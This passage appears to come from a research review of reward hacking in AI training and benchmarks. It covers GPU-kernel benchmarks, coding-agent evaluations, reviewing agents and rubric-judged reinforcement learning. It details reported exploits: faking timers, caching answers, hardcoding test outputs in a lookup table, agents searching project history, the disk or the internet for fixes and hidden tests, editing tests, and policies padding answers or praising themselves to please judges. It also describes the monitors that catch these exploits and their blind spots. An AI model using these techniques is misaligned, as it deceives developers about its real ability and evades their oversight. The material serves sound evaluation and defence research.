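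Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from recent AI models. They ran AI agents on the problems to produce strong solutions for later entrants to beat. The agents submitted code, received results and built on one another's work. The team rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as hacks, and sorted the exploits it found into three families.

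Concurrency exploits hide work from the timer, for instance by running it on a second stream (100 submissions) or in a background thread. State caching relies on the benchmark running each program many times. The program stores the answer it computes during the correctness check and returns it during the timed runs (67 submissions). Environment manipulation changes the test conditions. In 134 submissions, the program replaced a timing function with one that reported a lower time. In 259, the largest group of all, it calculated with 16-bit numbers where the problem called for 32-bit ones, then converted the result back.

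Several of these exploits also appeared when Li and colleagues trained CUDA-L1. Besides using extra streams, its kernels stored results under the memory address of the input and returned them when a new input had the same address. The stored result was usually wrong for the new input but in a few cases was close enough to pass. Other kernels reduced the problem size, for example by processing a smaller batch. Reinforcement learning and a search by agents thus found some of the same loopholes, which suggests that the test programs were more at fault than either method.

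Some of the cases could have been accidents. In one submission, the program recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay later, a standard technique for saving time. The recording step did the calculation and filled in the correct output, but the replays did no work because the program had not specified which stream one component should use. Lin and colleagues list this as a particularly sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could make the same mistake in good faith and get the same speed score.

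### Correct code that speeds up the wrong part

A model can also write a real kernel, run it and use its output, yet gain almost no speed. In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this lazy optimisation. The model replaces a trivial step, such as a simple sum, and leaves the slow steps to PyTorch. The usual way to save time on such tasks is fusion, in which one kernel performs several steps without writing the intermediate results to memory.

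In one lazy example, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. Even if the kernel had taken no time, the program would have run only 1.00014 times as fast. In a better solution, fused kernels accounted for 86.15% of the GPU time.

Lazy optimisation differs from the hacks above because the grader accurately reports that the program is correct and that its speedup is about 1. The reward for that result is still high. In *Dr. Kernel*'s basic formula, a correct kernel's reward is 1 plus its speedup, so a lazy kernel gets 2.0 and one that is 20% faster than the reference gets 2.2. The extra 0.2 is small given that the faster kernel is much harder to write and more likely to fail. Papers differ on whether to call this behaviour reward hacking. *Kevin* applies the term to its stronger model, which fused only the simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch.

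Lazy optimisation is easy to miss because common measures count it as success. One of them, Fast@1, is the share of kernels that are correct and at least as fast as the reference. Fast@1.2 requires them to be at least 1.2 times as fast. In Liu and colleagues' early training, Fast@1 kept improving while Fast@1.2 levelled off after about 100 steps. AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training rewarded correctness but not speed, scored 30.6% on Fast@1 and 9.2% on Fast@1.2 on KernelBench's second level, which consists of sequences of operations.

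Liu and colleagues considered two explanations for the plateau. One was that the reward did not distinguish trivial improvements from important ones. Changing the reward raised Fast@1.2 substantially, which supports this explanation. The other was that training was unstable, because the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model assigned slightly different probabilities to the same text. When they discarded attempts where these probabilities differed, training became smoother, but Fast@1.2 still stopped at about the same level.

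### Defences and their measured effects

The change to the reward relied on profiling, which means measuring how much time each part of a program takes. Liu and colleagues added a term for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

reward = 1 + speedup + (time in the model's kernels / total GPU time)

The lazy kernel still earns about 2.0, while a kernel with a speedup of 1.2 that accounts for 86% of the time earns about 3.06. The team also discarded every training attempt in which this share was below 30%, and some of those between 30% and 40%. A kernel that does all the work at half the reference's speed earns 2.5, more than a lazy kernel that matches the reference. The formula therefore doesn't fully support the team's argument that the new term cannot encourage slow kernels because it never exceeds 1, whereas the speedup can reach 3. The rise in Fast@1.2 suggests that this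 loophole did not dominate training.

The clearest measurement of outright hacks comes from the same project's execution-based check, which records the Triton kernels a program launches and marks the program as incorrect if it launches none. Training stopped improving after about 50 steps when the team switched the check off, but continued to improve for much longer with it on. AutoTriton's developers used a weaker check, which gave zero reward to code without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. A model can pass that check by writing the marker and never calling the kernel. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of AutoTriton's outputs on KernelBench's first level were hacks.

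Static reachability analysis checks code without running it. It follows every name the code mentions, starting from where the program begins, and rejects the program if none of them leads to a new kernel. Tehrani and colleagues use this as their first filter. It should catch the baseline kernel and the forgotten kernel in their list. The other four hacks do mention a new kernel along the path from the starting point, even the ghost optimisation, where the branch never runs. The team therefore has GPT-5 judge the remaining programs, with a list of known hacks and the option to report an unknown kind. The rise in correctness from 43.7% to 77.0% reflects the whole training method, so it can't be credited to these two filters.

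Testing on random inputs helps catch incorrect kernels. Li and colleagues used 1,000 inputs per kernel because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient. A kernel that fails on 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of passing five random tests and about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. But more inputs don't help catch a kernel that gives correct answers and does its work where the timer doesn't measure it.

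CUDA-L1's training also uses reward smoothing, which converts each reward into standard deviations from the mean and clips anything beyond 1.5. A lone hack among 16 attempts would normally have an advantage of almost +3.9, so a limit of +1.5 would slow its spread considerably, although training would still reinforce it. But GRPO standardises the rewards in each group. If it does so after the clipping, the lone hack's advantage returns to almost +3.9, because standardising a group with only two distinct rewards gives the same result however small the gap between them.

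The same project has a model judge inspect the code whenever the reward suddenly jumps. The judge also receives the three most similar cases from a database of every hack found so far. This method suits hacks that recur with small variations. It is less suited to copies of the reference, because their speedup of 1 would cause no jump, and to new kinds of hack, which have no close match in the database. One hack was discovered only because GitHub users noticed it. The program returned an object that looked like a finished result but did its calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues then added a test that the output occupies real memory before the timer stops.

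Li and colleagues' overall speedups do not show the separate effect of each defence (random inputs, smoothing and the judge). Their full system had an average speedup of 3.12, compared with 2.41 for a version that used ordinary GRPO, but the two differed mainly in whether the model saw earlier kernels and their scores in its prompt.

Lin and colleagues combine many of these measures. Their test program moves the data to a new memory address before each run, so that stored results no longer match, and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. A judge reads every submission, and people review any solution that might become a new baseline. The 14.5% rejection rate shows that these measures catch many hacks, but not how many they miss. The benchmark also bans extra streams altogether, which prevents legitimate kernels from using them to save time.

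SOL-ExecBench has one further safeguard that doesn't require anyone to know the hack in advance. It calculates the least time that the hardware could need:

minimum time = the larger of (calculations needed / peak calculations per second) and (data moved / peak memory bandwidth)

If the minimum time for the invented kernel above were 10 milliseconds, a recorded time of 1.05 milliseconds would be physically impossible, and the team would investigate. But the minimum depends only on the size of the data, so a legitimate program that exploits a pattern in the values could run faster. This check would also miss a hack that cut the recorded time from 20 milliseconds to 11, which is still above the minimum.

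### What a speed score leaves out

A kernel's measured speedup depends on the reference it is compared with. Liu and colleagues' larger model, Dr. Kernel-14B, reached a speedup of 1.2 on 25.6% of its attempts at KernelBench's second level when the reference was ordinary PyTorch. When PyTorch's compiler optimised the reference first, the figure fell to 1.9%. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were 10 times as fast as the reference and still more than 10 times slower than the hardware allows.

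A speedup also depends on the data sizes and hardware used to measure it. *Kevin* warns that its measurements hold only for each task's fixed input sizes and the GPU model used. Li and colleagues optimised CUDA-L1's kernels for Nvidia's A100, where the median speedup was 1.42×, compared with 1.18× on the RTX 3090.

Numerical accuracy is scored only as pass or fail. Tehrani and colleagues accept a kernel if every number in its output differs from the reference by less than 0.001, so an error of 0.0009 is scored the same as no error. If less precise arithmetic is faster, training favours the least accurate kernel that still passes. How much error is acceptable depends on what the kernel is for, so SOL-ExecBench permits 16-bit arithmetic on some 32-bit problems if the result stays within a tight tolerance. The same shortcut can therefore be a hack in one problem and a sensible optimisation in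 another.

Readability and maintainability don't affect the score. Tehrani and colleagues criticise compiler-generated kernels as training examples because they tend to lack clear structure, meaningful names and explanatory comments, which makes them hard to maintain. Yet their own reward measures only correctness and speed, so GPT-5 gets no reward for writing clearer code. Hacks are also harder to find in unreadable code. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained compiled machine code stored as a long text string, so reviewers had no source code to read.

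## Large programs graded by tests and by a reviewing agent

A GPU kernel does a single job, so a grader can compare its whole output with the right answer. Larger programs have many features that users combine in ways nobody lists in advance. Ten features form 45 pairs that might interfere, and forty form 780. Developers usually test features one at a time, so most combinations go unchecked. A coding agent can therefore pass every test with a program that breaks in ordinary use.

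Tests also don't measure whether code is good enough to keep. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes to those projects. According to The Decoder, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. They could reject a change because its main function failed, it broke other code or the code quality was poor. Some of these rejections are noise, since the maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR scales its results to account for this.

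Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench and its variants, the usual benchmarks for coding agents, take their tasks from the history of public projects. The agent receives a project as it was before its developers fixed a bug, and the benchmark scores the agent's fix with the tests that accompanied the developers' fix. OpenAI points out that such tests check one specific change rather than every valid solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro because their tests require more than the task description specifies. Of the fixes that had failed only the flagged tests, 61% passed after a model loosened those tests.

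*The Verification Horizon* gives examples of faulty tasks from training data. In one task the whole instruction is "do-while loop", but the tests also require an unrelated operator. In another, the expected output contains a spelling mistake. The Qwen Team had an agent inspect each task and removed those with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the rest gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third. Faulty tasks were much more common among tasks the policy never solved, so a task with a pass rate of zero may be broken and not just hard.

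### Features that work alone but not together

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run repeatedly as it works. These check each feature separately. The held-out tests combine the same features, and the specification warns that users will do so. A reference program passes both sets, which shows that the demands are compatible. The measure is a difference:

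gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. In SQL, JOIN links two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING keeps the groups that meet a condition. Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each command. A query that joined employees to their departments, grouped them by a column from the join and then filtered the groups would fail, because the GROUP BY code couldn't find the columns that JOIN had added. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

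A more blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the table. GRPO would favour the table for the same reason.

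Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, although they found deliberate exploits to be rare and acknowledge that the disconnected database code was not one. An agent that honestly tried to build the database and failed at the hard part would have the same gap, and its high visible score would be a misjudgement. But a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

More capable models had a smaller gap between their scores on the visible and held-out tests, though even the strongest still had one. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, passed more of the held-out tests. The gap may shrink because stronger models game tests less, or simply because they write better software.

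The gap grows with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size predicts the gap in any single run poorly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which multiply faster than the tests. The benchmark's design adds to this effect because the shortest and longest groups of tasks average almost the same number of visible tests, 53 and 54, while their reference programs average 5,100 and 45,600 lines. Each test therefore covers about 96 lines in the first group and 840 in the second.

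Adding visible tests that combined features did not reliably narrow the gap. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's rose by 25 and several others barely changed. The database has only 11 held-out tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. Giving agents more steps to refine their programs didn't close the gap either.

People who closely supervise an agent can still miss faults that their tests don't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's tests, it scored 97.8% on the visible set and 83.3% on the held-out set. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard suite contained only valid programs,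 so nobody had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

### Monitoring how an agent reaches its solution

Held-out tests examine only the finished program, so an agent that copies a correct fix from the internet also passes them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests did little to improve the detection of hacks on programming problems, whereas a model judge detected the unambiguous cases well. A sudden jump in score can also be a sign of hacking. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the company's model at the top of the leaderboard, but its results on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team looked for a hack.

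The Qwen Team studied reward hacking in training. It deleted later versions of each project from the stored history and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it before reviewing what its model Qwen-Turbo did in its attempts. Overall, 60.0% of the attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
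| Choosing changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up information about the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two kinds of lookup were associated with an above-average pass rate. The team concludes that cleaning up the projects had removed much of the advantage of the other five kinds of shortcut. That may be right, but if agents use shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, a shortcut could help somewhat and still be associated with a below-average pass rate.

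To discourage shortcuts, the team added a monitor that examines the whole attempt, not just the final code. It records the agent's commands, its internet access, the files it opens and edits, and its use of git, which stores a project's past versions. The monitor checks this record against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the developers' original fix or searching for its identification code. Each entry specifies the evidence to look for, what the behaviour could leak and how to respond. When an attempt matches a pattern, the training procedure applies a token-level penalty that lowers the reward for the shortcut. Basic GRPO can't single out part of an attempt in this way.

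The team updates the list during training because a fixed list would cover only the shortcuts found before training began. At regular intervals, a reviewing model reads a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new shortcut that recurs, the team adds the pattern to the list for the next round.

The results below separate clean passes, in which the monitor found nothing, from passes in which it found a shortcut.

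| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, with monitor | Shortcut passes, no monitor | Shortcut passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary test score counts both kinds of pass. It averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so a developer who looked only at test results would have picked the wrong model. Late in the unmonitored run, clean passes fell sharply while the test score stayed high.

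A pass counts as "clean" if the monitor detected no shortcut. The same monitor shaped the training and scored the outcome, so passes that used a shortcut missing from its list would also count as clean. The monitor may also miss a fix that the model remembers from earlier training, because there may be no suspicious command to detect. The drop from 28.57% to 0.56% is therefore good evidence that the policy stopped using the listed shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it stopped taking shortcuts altogether.

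Rerunning the agents with the known shortcuts blocked gives a more independent check. Jain did this for other models as part of Cursor's audit, reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. With the project history removed and internet access restricted, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

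### Searching for answers that aren't there

Blocking shortcuts doesn't stop agents from trying them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran eight recent models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and other developers on 20 tasks from three large projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. The environment had no internet connection and no later versions of the code, and agents could read files but not change them. Each model ran three times on each task.

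Nearly every model looked for the existing fix, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks were easy: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label to an image format. Models differed widely on the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, where each of the two MiniMax models looked for the fix on nine and Kimi K2.7 Code did so on one. These figures count a task if a model looked for the fix in any of the three runs, so they aren't rates per run.

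Gui sorts the attempts into three levels of severity. The lowest level is looking for later versions through ordinary git commands or trying to reach the project's website. The next is searching git's internal storage for deleted versions. The highest is searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that benchmark designers often copy a project at an early date and may leave the later fix in storage. It searched git's storage, tested the internet connection and looked for a second copy of the code on the disk. When all of this failed, it settled on a plan of its own.

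*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports rates per run for three openly available models tested on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. A panel of three model judges read the record of each run.

| Conditions | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed with a successful shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, internet on | 60.7–90.1% | 35.7–72.1% |
| Standard prompt, internet off | 58.7–91.0% | 15.2–26.3% |
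| Instruction to work independently, internet on or off | 9.4–14.2% | 2.9–6.6% |

Cutting off the internet made shortcuts less successful but hardly less common. The instruction naming the forbidden sources worked much better. With the internet on, it lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's overall pass rate from 89.6% to 76.9%, the same rate the model had under the standard prompt with the internet off. People who checked a sample of that model's runs agreed with the judges on 87.8% of attempts.

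Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. This is an interpretation, because the study didn't examine any model's training. The Qwen experiment gives it some support, since the share of the policy's passes that relied on shortcuts grew during training without the monitor. The effect of a plain instruction suggests another possibility, that models often treat looking up a fix as permitted unless someone forbids it. Programmers look up existing fixes in ordinary work, and some commands in the most severe category, such as listing installed software, are also routine. Gui accepts this explanation for one task about a broken build system.

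That task was the only one on which Claude Opus 4.8, the study's baseline, made any of the listed searches. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's audit suggests otherwise: Opus 4.8 Max found the published fix online in 57% of its attempts. The set-ups differed in that Cursor's agents had internet access and could edit code. Jain also notes that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

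### An agent that reviews the whole program

When an agent writes a complete program from a description, there may be no tests to run. The description rarely specifies the internal design, and each version of the program can fail in its own way. The Qwen Team used a reviewing agent to grade such programs. The reviewer turns the description into a checklist, examines the code against it and produces an overall score.

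A reviewer can notice faults that a pass/fail check misses. In one case from *SWE-Cycle* (2026), an agent had to write tests for a command-line tool's handling of unusual file names. Its tests covered one checksum mode but not another. An automatic check accepted the tests in full, but a reviewing agent gave them 0.25.

The Qwen Team tested its reviewer on 104 programming tasks, each with up to four candidate programs. The reviewer's choice is correct if that program also scores highest on the original project's tests. With four candidates, a random choice would be right a quarter of the time. The average loss is the mean difference between the best candidate's test score and the chosen candidate's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

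| Version | Problem the new instructions addressed | Best candidate picked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading code without running it | 57.9% | 0.086 |
| 2 | Not checking that the whole program works | 63.9% | 0.088 |
| 3 | Repairing or excusing the code under review | 62.4% | 0.081 |
| 4 | Reading far more code than necessary | 67.4% | 0.089 |
| 5 | Rules thought to lack detail | 59.6% | 0.098 |

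The first reviewer only read the code and passed programs that looked plausible but were wrong. After the team told it to run tests, it mostly tested single functions and still gave high scores to some programs that didn't work as a whole. It also confused its role with the programmer's, sometimes fixing bugs before scoring the code, running the candidate's own tests instead of writing new ones, or arguing that a failed test didn't matter. For version 5, the team added more procedures and long lists of banned commands. Most measures got worse, apparently because the model couldn't follow so many rules and still judge well.

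The gain from 57.9% to 67.4% is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The reviewer made fewer wrong choices, but the average loss per wrong choice rose from about 0.20 to 0.27, so the overall average loss did not fall. With about 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move the percentage by five points. In a later comparison of models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, apparently the same model, scored 62.6% with the version 4 instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in that comparison, with 70.4% and an average loss of 0.052.

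The reviewer is evaluated against a set of tests, so correctly marking down a program for a fault that the original tests don't cover can count as an error. Agreement with the tests shows that the reviewer can substitute for tests when none exist, but not that it can judge the other qualities a program is meant to have.

The team also used a reviewer to select training examples. They trained a model to imitate the 9,139 programs that the reviewer scored at least 8, which raised the model's benchmark score from 11.41 to 23.52. The same number of randomly chosen programs raised it to 21.61, so the reviewer's selection added about two points and the training itself accounted for the rest. Longer training on all 19,050 programs, unfiltered, raised it to 24.75. Reinforcement learning against the reviewer would give the model a chance to learn what the reviewer overrates, but here the reviewer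 only scored a fixed collection of programs.

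## Open-ended answers scored against a list of criteria

Most research on training directly against a rubric has been in medicine, science and instruction following (where an answer must obey a list of stated constraints). Developers now score software and design in the same way, so the results are relevant here. Mahmoud and colleagues cite recent projects that grade coding agents with rubrics, one of which also uses tests. The next section covers rubrics for web pages.

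### A weak judge and a strong one

In experiments published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and on scientific questions. They trained it once with a weak judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B). On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The weak judge costs much less to run, which is partly why developers still train with judges like it.

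The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and both the training judge and the panel marked the answers. The team then picked out the criteria that the training judge credited at this check but not at the previous one, since these show what the policy has apparently just learned. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel rejects:

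exploitation rate = (total weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (total weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the training judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject eight of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation.

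Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge's own scores did not reveal the problem, because they kept rising until the end of training or very close to it. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge likewise improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

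The number of wrong credits grew during training, so the rise in the exploitation rate, which is a share, cannot be due only to the policy having fewer real improvements left to make. The policy's small size does not explain the rise either, because with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The low, steady rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret because the panel also makes mistakes. The team compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, an expert might side with either, so some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's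 errors.

Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in view. The team then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers when it can't see the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

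The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the criteria, what it would write if shown them. In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. But the comparison is always with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

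### Three ways to give credit wrongly

Across the four runs, the team collected 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The software examples below are invented.

| Type of failure | Share of cases | Example criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | "The form rejects invalid email addresses and explains the problem beside the field" | The form rejects the address but gives no explanation |
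| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "The documentation explains how to restore a backup" | The program has a restore function, but the documentation never mentions it |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "The program stores passwords as salted hashes" | The program encrypts the passwords, which is a different and reversible protection |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions under both, and these proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures reflect limits of rubric checking in general, not the weaknesses of one model. The first type persisted even though the grading instructions told every judge to mark a criterion unmet if any part of it was missing.

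### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. To separate a rubric's omissions from a judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when judging without it.

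In ratings given without the rubric, the trained model's answers became more complete but worse overall. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and the overall rating from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The likely explanation is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 26% to 60%, while its score on the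 criteria about correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

As the policy met more of the criteria for what to include, its answers contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. An answer with 10 claims and one error might become an answer with 30 claims and three errors. Under the judges' instructions, an answer with one or two errors scored 5 for factual correctness and one with three or four scored 3, so the longer answer would lose two points even though its error rate was the same.

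The instructions also told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it causes part of the preference for the original model, and different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The judges favoured the trained model with the rubric and the original without it on 33% of the HealthBench questions with a clear winner both times, compared with 70% in the main test. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoidance, so the smaller effect fits the explanation. The team never trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics, which would have tested the explanation directly.

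The two problems are partly connected. When judged without a rubric, the models trained with the strong judge also declined less than those trained with the weak one. The decline was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. A better judge therefore limits some of the damage from an incomplete rubric, although the trained models still did worse than the original model in all four runs.

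A software rubric could have the same imbalance. If it lists twenty features to include but has no criteria for duplicated code, unnecessary settings or a confusing menu, a policy can earn more by adding to the program without being penalized for clutter.

### Planting a bias in the judge

All of this evidence depends on some models disagreeing with others, and nobody knows exactly which biases the training judge had. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove that uncertainty by adding a known bias. Their system, called CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric in the ordinary way. The other checks only for a planted feature and gives 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't:

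reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

If a good answer scores 0.8 on the rubric and a poor one scores 0.5 but gets a 0.5 bonus for praising itself, the poor one wins by 1.0 to 0.8. The team records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so it can see when the policy begins to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

It tested four biases, which favoured particular words, comforting or well-wishing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed three-part structure. Each bias had one run on HealthBench and one on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The team dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the favoured feature passed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations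 of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Planted bias | Start of hacking, VerInstruct | Start of hacking, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Well-wishing phrases | None | Step 68 |
| Three-part structure | Step 301 | None |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For each bias, they asked whether the feature was already more common in successful answers, meaning those with an ordinary score above 0.5:

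odds ratio = (odds that a successful answer has the feature) / (odds that an unsuccessful answer has it)

If 20% of successful answers and a third of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, and the odds ratio is 0.5. The measured ratios for self-praise were similar, at 0.53 and 0.57. The ratio was 1.02 for well-wishing phrases on HealthBench, where a kind closing line suits a medical conversation. When training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces features that often accompany them, so the policy soon produces such a feature often enough to learn that it increases the reward. Training for quality discourages features found mainly in poor answers, so the policy takes longer to discover the bonus for them.

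Within each dataset, biases with higher ratios always took hold earlier. But there are only six runs, and the pattern does not hold perfectly when the two datasets are combined. The word bias on VerInstruct had the highest ratio, 1.09, yet two of the HealthBench biases took hold sooner.

The team guesses that hacking didn't appear in two settings because the feature was too rare. This fits GRPO, since a bonus that no answer in the group receives can't change the advantages. A single answer that happened to have the feature could start the hacking, so the policy might still have found these biases in a longer run.

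Once hacking began, the feature usually spread fast, and the share of answers containing it rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part structure spread more slowly. When the team asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the particular words every time but the three-part structure in only 66% of attempts, so a feature that is hard to produce seems to spread slowly even after the policy discovers it. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 had little effect on this slow spread or on the order in which the features began to be hacked.

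The hacked models got worse at the tasks they were trained on. Training on HealthBench with no planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. A general test could miss this decline. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests, the model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores to some of the same habits.

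They also built an agent that reads training logs to find when hacking began. It compares early answers with late ones, using only the prompts, rubrics, answers and combined scores. In five of the six runs with hacking, its best version came within 16 steps of the reference date, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors, which judged each sampled step separately, raised no alarm in three of the six. The comparison included no runs without hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

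### Changing the criteria during training

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one has the clearest measured effect on judge error. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it cut the final exploitation rate from 65% to about 20%. But a judge has to mark every attempt in training, so the cost adds up. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and changed the rubric instead. At each training step, they removed a random share of each question's criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. They scored all attempts at a question in that step on the same remaining criteria, because scores from different lists would not be comparable. Removing criteria needs no extra calls to the judge.

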